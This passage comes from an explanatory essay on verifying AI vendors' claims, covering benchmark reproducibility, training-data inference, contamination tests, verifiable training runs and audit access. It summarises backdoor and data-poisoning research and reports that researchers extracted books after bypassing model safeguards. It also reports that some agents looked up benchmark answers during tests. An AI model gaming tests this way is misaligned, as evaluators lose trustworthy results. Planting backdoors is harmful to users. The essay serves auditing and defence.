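Full disclosure made the problem easier to trace. Each result listed the compiler and its version. ServeTheHome checked about 100 results and found the warning on those from older versions but not on those from version 2023.2.3. If testers had published only scores, SPEC would have had no simple way to tell which were affected.

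SPEC has since made its rule more precise. The rules for the 2017 suite (SPEC, 2020) required that techniques "improve performance for a class of programs larger than" the suite itself. The 2026 rules ban "benchmark specials" and give tests for recognizing them. For example, a technique is acceptable if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. It fails if it recognizes a SPEC program by its name or depends on information that could have come only from the benchmark. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to test it on new tasks of the same kind, written after its training.

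### Inspect, Petri and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models, in 2024. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer. A solver can be a single prompt or a complete agent with tools. Inspect logs the messages, scores and settings. If a vendor published the dataset, solver, scorer and log for a reported score, an outsider could run the same test with one command and compare the two logs task by task. If the vendor published only the dataset and scorer, the outsider would have to guess the solver.

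Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests how AI models behave in conversations. The tester writes a short description of a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud. One model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test, inventing the users and tool results. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions, which it published with the code.

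An outsider can repeat this procedure but can't reproduce the same conversations, because the auditor responds to whatever the tested model does and both produce partly random text. They can compare average scores over many conversations, but only if they use the same auditor and judge. When these are closed models, they have the same versioning problem as the tested model. Like other black-box tests, Petri is better for refuting a safety claim than for confirming one.

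*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that use tools. It describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The team published the logs of every run and the software that runs the tests. Outsiders can therefore check a result by reading what the agent did, without paying to run the test again.

Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answers. They also found that one harness for a customer-service test leaked data that invalidated its results, so they removed that harness from their analysis after having spent a significant amount on its runs. Only the vendor can find such a fault in a private harness.

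Using one open harness for several models also makes comparisons fairer. Before this work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models with the same harness. But Kapoor and colleagues couldn't prevent some companies from changing the weights behind an endpoint without notice, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its different reasoning settings allow. These settings can affect accuracy. Surprisingly, models that reasoned for longer were less accurate in most of the comparisons.

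### The gpt-oss and Devstral gaps

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The leaderboard used an open harness, while OpenAI used its own and disclosed little about it beyond a tool for running commands in a container.

Chance can't explain this gap. If both scores cover all 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

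√(0.624 × 0.376 / 500 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The gap of 36.4 points is about twelve times as large. The formula treats the two sets of tasks as independent samples, and since they are really the same tasks, the true uncertainty is probably smaller still. But the calculation doesn't identify the cause. The harness, the settings, the inference code or an error on either side could all produce such a gap.

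Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, looked for the cause in the leaderboard's published logs. The model had tried 860 times to use a tool called `apply_patch`, which the leaderboard's harness didn't provide. Mavrin suspected that OpenAI had trained the model with this tool, and that other familiar tools might be missing too. He worked out what they were from the behaviour of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b:

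1. He gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, defined no tools, and recorded which ones it tried to use anyway.
2. He asked it to list its tools. It named more than 170 in one group, but most were inventions, so he kept the few that it also tried to use.
3. He told it to call each tool by name, to learn what information it expected to supply.
4. He defined these tools in the system message and checked that the model used them. On suitable prompts, it called the tool for listing directories 98.6% of the time, up from 29.4%.

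Mavrin took `apply_patch` from the Codex harness. OpenAI had thus published one of the missing parts of its test, but in a different product.

He also wrote a harness that uses Harmony, the message format in which OpenAI trained the model. Most software converts Harmony into a more common format, which may distort the messages. With both changes, gpt-oss-20b came very close to OpenAI's published scores:

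| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest) with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that the smaller model could reach these scores, since it did so when someone outside the company tested it with weights and a harness that anyone can download. It doesn't show that OpenAI used the same harness, because different harnesses can give similar scores. Mavrin also restarted high-reasoning runs that had filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) until they finished. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered the score, and it isn't known how OpenAI handled such runs.

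The evidence about gpt-oss-120b is indirect, because Mavrin didn't rerun it. He describes its 36-point gap as the expected effect of an unsuitable harness, which probably explains most of it. The smaller model scored more than twice as high with his harness as the larger one did on the leaderboard. But reasoning effort may also have contributed, since it changed the smaller model's score by 7 points. Mavrin also didn't test the tools and the message format separately.

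Devstral Small 2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral, has a smaller gap, scoring 68% with Mistral's harness and 56.4% with the leaderboard's open one. With 500 tasks, this gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance is again an unlikely explanation. Nobody has rebuilt Mistral's harness in the same way, so the cause could be missing tools, different settings or something else.

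The higher of a model's two scores is better evidence of what the model can do, but the lower one may be closer to what a customer gets after connecting the model to an ordinary coding tool. If the vendor publishes its harness, customers can get the higher score themselves.

### Choosing which results to publish

A vendor can also mislead with accurate scores if it runs many tests and publishes only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, made this criticism of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers could use this data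 to train models that voters would prefer.

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured rating will on average be about 20 points above the true rating, just by luck. Someone who sees only that rating can't correct for this without knowing how many variants were tested.

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer. It also said that it published ratings only for released models, so that developers couldn't report the highest score from their tests. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, since new votes after the release gradually correct a lucky rating. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about unequal access, because a developer with more variants and more data can still learn more about what voters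 like. LMArena also disputed several of the paper's figures. Many of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second place on Chatbot Arena for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation. The downloadable weights were for a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta had called the high-scoring version "experimental" in its announcement, and said afterwards that it tried out many custom variants. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. SPEC requires that customers be able to obtain every component, so its rules would have allowed such a score only as a labelled estimate.

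### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Some benchmark creators keep their tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the tasks. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

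On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. It later confirmed that OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems for its own checks. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and had downloaded the problems only long after finalizing its training data.

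These replies may well be true, but an outsider couldn't verify them. A verbal agreement leaves nothing to inspect, and a score doesn't show whether the developer had studied the questions.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the lower result didn't prove that the earlier score was inflated, as some people concluded. OpenAI had used 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, and Epoch used 290 from a later one. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness or more computing power. OpenAI said it had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use, so it wasn't the model from December. The first score could therefore have been accurate, but customers couldn't get the system that produced it.

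### What a vendor must publish

Few published scores come with the details needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from many sources in one database and checks whether each has a minimal set of details. These are the temperature and maximum answer length for ordinary tests, plus the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits for agents. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details.

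Where developers and independent testers had both reported the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included on average none of the basic details, compared with 16.6% for the independent testers' entries. These figures describe what reached the database, so some developers may have published details that its software missed. Independent checks are also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. When Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 groups of results from several organizations, they found that the results in 94 groups differed by more than their 5% threshold.

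Their list is too short for a complex agent. Mavrin would still have had to work out the tools if OpenAI had published only a harness's name and its limits. A repeatable score needs at least:

- **The exact model.** For open weights, a checksum is enough. For a closed model, the vendor has to name a fixed version and keep it available to outsiders.
- **The tasks and scoring code.** The vendor should give their version and list any tasks that it left out. If another model marks the answers, the vendor also needs to identify that model and its instructions.
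- **The whole harness.** This includes the prompts, the tool definitions, the message format, and the rules for retrying or stopping a run.
- **The settings.** These include the temperature, the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, time and cost. For open weights, the version of the inference code belongs here too.
- **The number of attempts and how the vendor combined them.** A model that gets one attempt at each task will usually score lower than one that gets ten and keeps the best.
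- **The result for each task, preferably with logs.** An outsider whose total differs can then find the tasks responsible. With 500 tasks and a score near 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so small differences in the total aren't informative.

If the tasks have to stay private, the vendor can't publish the second item on the list. An independent organization that holds the tasks can still repeat the test, as long as it gets the other items and discloses who has seen the tasks and who paid for them.

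A vendor should also report how many variants it tested and whether it trained the model on similar tasks. Outsiders can reproduce a score without this information, but they need it to judge whether the score predicts anything beyond the benchmark. A vendor that can't supply all these details could follow SPEC's practice and mark the score "est."

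## Checking claims about undisclosed training data

Most developers keep their training data closed, so outsiders can't inspect it to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The same goes for OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss-120b, and for any company's promise that it doesn't train on its customers' files.

UNIX vendors faced a similar question about where their source code came from. Anyone with two source files could settle it by comparing them, as the parties did in the BSD lawsuit of the early 1990s. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text, so they contain no documents to compare. Each document changes most of the numbers by a tiny amount, and later documents change them again. Outsiders can only look for traces of a document in the model's behavior.

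### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed an early version for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). A classifier often responds differently to records it was trained on, for example with more confidence, so the researchers trained a second model to recognize the difference. The method worked on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

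To check whether a language model was trained on a text, the tester normally needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of the text. Open weights provide these probabilities, but many closed services don't. A text to which the model assigns unusually high probabilities may have been in its training data, or may just be easy to predict. The strongest methods correct for this by training many reference models on similar data, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

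In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of these methods on a scale that few outsiders could match. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 of them for each attack in their main experiments. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the method scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

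When the target model had seen each text once, as is common in large training runs, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. At that AUC, the method would put the wrong text first in about 30% of pairs. The AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Repetition makes detection easier. The AUC for a 44-million-weight model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Membership inference also works much better on fine-tuned models, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), so it may be more useful for checking whether a company fine-tuned a model on someone's private records than for checking its pretraining data.

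Some earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for methods that need much less compute. Hayes and colleagues explain that these papers compared texts from before the model's training cutoff with texts from after it. Such texts differ in their subjects and wording, so a method can score well just by separating old texts from new ones. In fairer comparisons, the same methods often did barely better than guessing.

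Near-copies cause false positives. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, so exact membership becomes "a blurred target". In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) described a hypothetical court case in which an auditor accuses a company of training on a sensitive record. The company then runs the auditor's method on similar records that it never used, and the method flags many of those too.

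Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a third party, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that hadn't trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires models trained without the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a large model that way. The objection seems right for ordinary documents, and a higher AUC wouldn't remove the problem.

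An author can make the test sound by preparing a text in advance. For example, the author could generate 1,000 random sentences, hide one chosen at random in a web page before anyone crawls it, and later rank all 1,000 by how well the model predicts them. If the model never saw the page, the hidden sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend such planted "canaries", along with watermarked data and the extraction of memorized text. Canaries can't help with documents that a developer has already collected.

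### Extracting memorized text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a text it was trained on, and it requires only ordinary access to the model's answers. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on four commercial closed-weight models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. Of the 13 books they tested, 11 were under copyright in the United States.

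Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the first Harry Potter book in response to plain requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 reproduced book text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced nearly all the text of four books, including two under copyright, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of Harry Potter. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the four companies. They told the companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing.

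Open weights make extraction easier because the tester controls how each word of the output is selected. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reconstructed a whole book from one of Meta's Llama models, starting from a single short passage. For some books, the Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times as much as the researchers had estimated as a worst case before the study.

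A model can also complete a text that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples, such as a list of dates, the letters of the alphabet and the terms of American presidents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the finding. The experimenters took 1,000 sequences that a small OLMo 2 model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the pretraining data, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model could still complete some of the sequences. The memorized texts were often software licences or other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

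Ahmed and colleagues guarded against such false positives by counting only long passages. Their software found passages that matched the book word for word, joined those separated by a few words, and discarded any result with fewer than 100 matching words. A model is extremely unlikely to produce 100 words of a particular novel by chance. Extraction is therefore the best evidence an outsider can get about closed training data. Among the methods here that need no planning before training, it is the only one likely to persuade a sceptical judge.

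But extraction doesn't reveal where the developer got the text. The same chapter could have come from a licensed copy, a pirated collection or a fan's website. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a text wasn't used, since models memorize only a small part of their training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and membership inference, so one method may detect a text that the other misses.

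### Tests for benchmark contamination

A benchmark score means less if the training data included the questions or answers. Testers can check for this contamination using only the model's text output, by giving it the beginning of a question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) tried this on mathematics problems, including 60 that the models couldn't have seen. When the models were given the first 80% of each problem, 8.6% of the results for unseen problems were exact matches. At that rate, a tester would wrongly flag about 43 questions in a benchmark of 500 unseen questions. The ending of a problem is often easy to guess, so the paper recommends showing at most 60% and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

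It also gives a reason to doubt clean results. The test heavily flagged some models that had probably seen the problems, but models fine-tuned from them recalled almost nothing. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) studied this more directly by training models on half of each benchmark's questions and checking whether ten detection methods could distinguish that half from the other. It found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can conceal earlier contamination. Developers of reasoning models use a lot of reinforcement learning, so this weakness affects the models whose scores attract the most attention.

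Other tests pool evidence from a whole benchmark and apply a threshold. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examines two, LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC. LLM Dataset Inference reports contamination when its p-value is below 0.1, so even if it works perfectly, it will wrongly flag one clean model in ten. CoDeC gives a score and treats anything above 0.8 as strong contamination, anything below 0.6 as clean, and the rest as inconclusive. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that tests that use the model's probabilities must also be recalibrated for different model families and tokenizers.

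Open weights let testers examine the model's internal activity too, but this hasn't helped much so far. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a test of this kind that got an AUC of 0.540 for texts that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for those that appeared twice. Unlike many earlier tests, this test didn't compare old texts with new ones.

The paper proposes a low-effort remedy for future benchmarks, in which the creators set aside a random share of the questions before publication and release them separately, or only on request. The published and reserved questions would then differ only by chance. If a model later did much better on the published ones, or found them much more predictable, it had probably been exposed to them in training. MMLU and three other widely used benchmarks have no reserved set, so testers have to argue about whether their comparison questions are similar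 to the published ones. The reserved questions have to stay private, which again requires trust in whoever holds them.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that reserving questions in a private test set deals with only one. For instance, some agents acquired the answers during the test itself by looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face. The paper concludes that whoever publishes a score is in the best position to disclose such problems. This is sensible, but two outside assessors often disagreed when they applied the paper's categories to the same documents, so the categories need more work before anyone can use them as a standard form.

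### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025.

The template covers the main public datasets, licensed and other private data, scraped websites, user data, and synthetic data. For scraped text, a provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also name its crawlers, give the collection dates, and describe how it respected copyright holders' requests not to use their work.

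A newspaper could use this list to learn that a developer had scraped its site heavily, and could then ask for payment or go to court, but it couldn't learn which articles the developer used. If the site isn't listed, it may be among the other 90% of scraped domains, or the developer may have got the articles from another site. The summary is also vague about size, with a middle category for text that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

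The summary is the provider's own account, and readers don't have the data to check it. But because the summary is public, they can compare it with other evidence. If a model reproduced long passages from a website's subscriber-only articles and the summary said the provider had used no such material, those passages would be evidence against the summary. The Commission can fine providers that don't comply, but the Act's preamble says that its enforcement body, the AI Office, should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

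### Why published data and code aren't enough

A few developers, such as Ai2 with OLMo 3, publish their training data and code along with the weights. Outsiders can search the data for a book or a benchmark question, which is far better than guessing from the model's behaviour. They still can't be sure that the published data and code produced the weights.

The obvious check is to repeat the training, if someone can afford it, but an outsider who does so will get slightly different weights and can't tell whether rounding or an undisclosed document caused the difference. Computers round nearly every result, so the order of additions matters. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of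 parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The tiny differences accumulate over a training run.

Even a few undisclosed documents could matter. Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made the models write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and it isn't clear whether so few documents could plant a more dangerous one in a much larger model. But a developer, or an outsider who got documents into a web crawl, could easily hide 250 among hundreds of millions.

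*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two backdoor constructions that rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. This theoretical result makes it doubtful that inspecting a finished model could rule out a backdoor.

One method uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature from the attacker, and if so gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Someone who can only send inputs can't forge the signature, so they have practically no chance of finding an input on which the two models differ. The method resembles Thompson's extra login password, except that seeing the attacker use one signature doesn't let anyone make another.

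The other construction is harder to guard against because it works even when the inspector has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can distinguish the result from a normally trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain simple kinds of network, not for language models, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. Still, an audit of how weights were produced has to include the random numbers.

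### Earlier ways to check a training run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to make the training process itself checkable. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The tolerance allows for rounding, but a dishonest developer could exploit it, and other researchers later found ways to forge such proofs.

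Proof-of-training-data, by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, uses a temporary effect of training. A model tends to predict a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. A verifier can therefore test each saved version of the model for this effect on the data that the developer says it had just been trained on. The method is good at catching a developer who substitutes a large part of the data, but a few hundred extra documents would probably be too small a change to detect.

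Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh dealt with rounding more directly in their 2024 paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. In their method, an outside auditor repeats the training while following the developer's rounding decisions, so that honest runs match. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare their runs at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps, finding the step where they diverged would take about 17 comparisons. However, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, which takes a lot of computing for a large model.

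### OPEN-1B

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) described a training run in September 2026 that outsiders can check one step at a time and bit for bit. They work at Gensyn, a company that wants to run machine learning on a network of strangers' computers and so needs a way to check their work. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, using 48 H100 chips, and published the data, the training code and the weights from every hundredth step.

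The run depends on a library called RepOps, which makes different kinds of hardware produce identical results. It adds numbers in a fixed order, even when a different order would be faster on a given chip. It always rounds after a multiplication and again after the following addition, because some chips combine the two operations and round only once. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics chips already do.

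The same problem affects the order of the data and the random numbers. Donaghy and colleagues derive both from a single published seed, 42. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the developer couldn't have changed individual draws without creating a mismatch. This closes the gap that Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction exploits, if one accepts that nobody searched for a seed with a hidden purpose. A familiar number like 42 makes such a search less plausible.

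After every step, the training software recorded hashes of the data, the weights, the gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) and the optimizer's state, which carries information from one step to the next. An auditor checks a step as follows:

1. They load the published state from before the step and the text that the seed assigns to it.
2. Their computer does the work of all 48 chips one after another, and adds up the gradients in the order that the cluster used.
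3. It updates the weights and computes the new hashes.
4. The auditor compares these with the published ones. A single different bit would change the hash.

The software runs on consumer NVIDIA cards, recent Macs and ordinary processors. By Gensyn's figures for one server, a typical step should take about 15 minutes on a single H100 and longer on most home computers. Many people can each check a few steps and combine their results.

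If every step matches, the final weights came from the published data and code. Donaghy and colleagues accept that a full match doesn't remove biases from the model, and the audit would also pass if somebody had poisoned one of the public datasets before training. An outsider can at least search those datasets, but can't read all 400 billion tokens. The audit covers only the initial training, so a claim like Meta's about extra safety training would need its own record.

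Donaghy and colleagues report that making the run reproducible meant it took about five times as long as an optimized PyTorch version. That comparison leaves out the hashing, which took about six seconds a step. With hashing included, the six servers processed 169,400 tokens a second, while PyTorch processed about 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the graphics chips. Because of the expense, OPEN-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. Developers of leading models are unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown voluntarily, so for now the run is a demonstration that reproducible training is possible.

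### How many steps to replay

The training run had 80,957 steps. If the developer had secretly altered *k* of them and an auditor replays *n* steps at random, the chance of finding at least one altered step is roughly

1 − (1 − *k*/80,957)^*n*.

For *k* = 100, this reaches 95% when *n* is about 2,420. An auditor who never picks the same step twice needs slightly fewer:

| Altered steps | Replays for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the run |
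|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,910 | 95% |
| 10 | 20,960 | 26% |
| 100 | 2,390 | 3% |
| 250 | 960 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 240 | 0.3% |

If a developer had scattered 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, random checks would find them with fairly little compute. But a main-phase step processes about 4.7 million tokens, so all 250 documents could fit into one. Although nobody has shown that a backdoor planted in a single step would survive the rest of training, an auditor who wants to rule this out has to replay nearly every step.

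Full weights are published only for every hundredth step, so an auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints presumably has to replay the run from the earlier one. With 2,390 picks spread over the whole run, that would mean replaying about two thirds of it. Choosing whole stretches of 100 steps is more efficient. If 100 altered steps are scattered at random, replaying 24 of the 810 stretches gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,400 steps, roughly the same number as in the table. If the developer put all 100 altered steps into one stretch, the auditor would need to replay about 770 stretches for the same chance.

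A complete check is feasible for a model this small. Replaying the whole run would take about 21,000 hours on one H100 at the speed of Gensyn's servers without hashing, and many chips could work on different parts of the run at once. At $3 an hour, this would cost about $63,000, which a consumer group or university could pay. Checking a leading model would cost far more because it has many more weights and trains on many more tokens.

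### The licence of RepOps

Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps, which does the arithmetic in every replay, "proprietary". Gensyn's other releases help clarify what this may mean. Gensyn has a public demonstration repository for the library, but it also uses RepOps in a product for running models reproducibly. That product is itself a mixed-source system, because Gensyn licenses the development kit's source code under the permissive MIT licence and supplies the reproducible operators as a binary under a separate proprietary licence.

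If auditors of OPEN-1B use the same kind of binary, they have to trust it. A malicious library could detect an altered step, as Thompson's compiler detected the login program, and return the expected result. Auditors also need the right version. Gensyn warns that an update to its inference product changed the exact output of one operation, so some older records may no longer pass its checks.

Someone could reduce this dependence by writing an independent library that follows the same order of operations and rounding rules. If the run was reported honestly, the new library should produce the same hashes, and an auditor could use it to check RepOps the way Wheeler used a second compiler to check the first.

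## Examining closed parts under a confidentiality agreement

A vendor that won't publish a component can still show it to outsiders who promise to keep it secret. AT&T sold access to the UNIX source code on these terms from the 1970s. AI companies have recently begun to show auditors unreleased models, training records and internal documents. Everyone else learns only what the confidentiality agreements allow these outsiders to report.

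### AT&T's source licences

Universities could get the source cheaply. Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices* describes the licence that a Dutch university received in December 1974 for a $150 fee. The licence allowed only educational and academic use, and the university couldn't disclose the software "or methods and concepts utilized therein" to anyone but the employees and students who needed it. Some university lawyers were uneasy about the restriction on concepts, since the designers of UNIX had already published them. The wording probably allowed John Lions, a lecturer in Sydney, to teach from the source and write his well-known commentary on it, but AT&T later tightened the terms.

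Companies paid far more. A 1975 document quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts* lists their price as $20,000. By about 1990, according to a reply from AT&T in *AT&T source license*, the newest release cost companies $100,000, while a university could license an older release for $1,200.

Recipients of Berkeley's UNIX also needed a source licence from AT&T, because Berkeley always shipped the complete source, which included AT&T code, as McKusick (1999) explains in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix*. Only in June 1989 did Berkeley separately release networking code that it had developed without AT&T's, and which did not require an AT&T licence. By then many organizations had the full source, as the 1983 version alone had gone out under more than 1,000 site licences in 18 months.

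McKusick also describes something close to an audit. In the mid-1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had to choose between Berkeley's networking code and a version by BBN, a contractor. It gave both to Mike Muuss of the Ballistic Research Laboratory, whom both sides regarded as independent. After a month he reported that Berkeley's code was more efficient and BBN's handled congestion better, but that BBN's crashed under some stress tests. McKusick worked on the Berkeley side, which won, so this may not be the fullest account, but the evaluator was chosen by the customer rather than by either developer.

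Licensees could publish at least some of what they found. Miller and colleagues identified the bugs in their 1990 fuzz study by file and line number, so anyone else with the same source could check them. But an AT&T licence didn't cover the code Sun or Hewlett-Packard had added to their own systems, so reading all the source of a commercial UNIX also required its vendor's consent.

### Why auditors asked for more than queries

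Early auditors of closed AI models had much less access than a UNIX licensee, because they could usually only send prompts and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for two further kinds of access. With access to the model's weights and internal activity, auditors can search for failures more thoroughly, study how the model produces an answer, and test how it behaves after further training. With the developer's data, code, documentation and internal test results, they can examine how the developer built the model and decide which tests are worth running.

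*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that any audit needs at least query access. Query access provides evidence about the system itself, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. Auditors can also easily repeat their queries. The two papers are compatible, but together they point to a trade-off, because fewer people can check an auditor's work when it relies on deeper access. A sceptical customer can rerun a set of prompts, at least until the vendor changes the model, but can't repeat an inspection of weights or internal documents.

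### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with its reasoning; some internal documents | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
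| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems, samples of training logs, part of the training data, records of decisions, staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

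At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. A favourable AAL-1 report therefore depends on the company having been truthful about what it handed over. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers get.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A company's best-known model may be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions isn't. A new system prompt or tool can also make a correct finding outdated within days.

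Practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. Those with more access worked under individual confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level, even though three of the co-authors worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

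### METR's reviews of Anthropic

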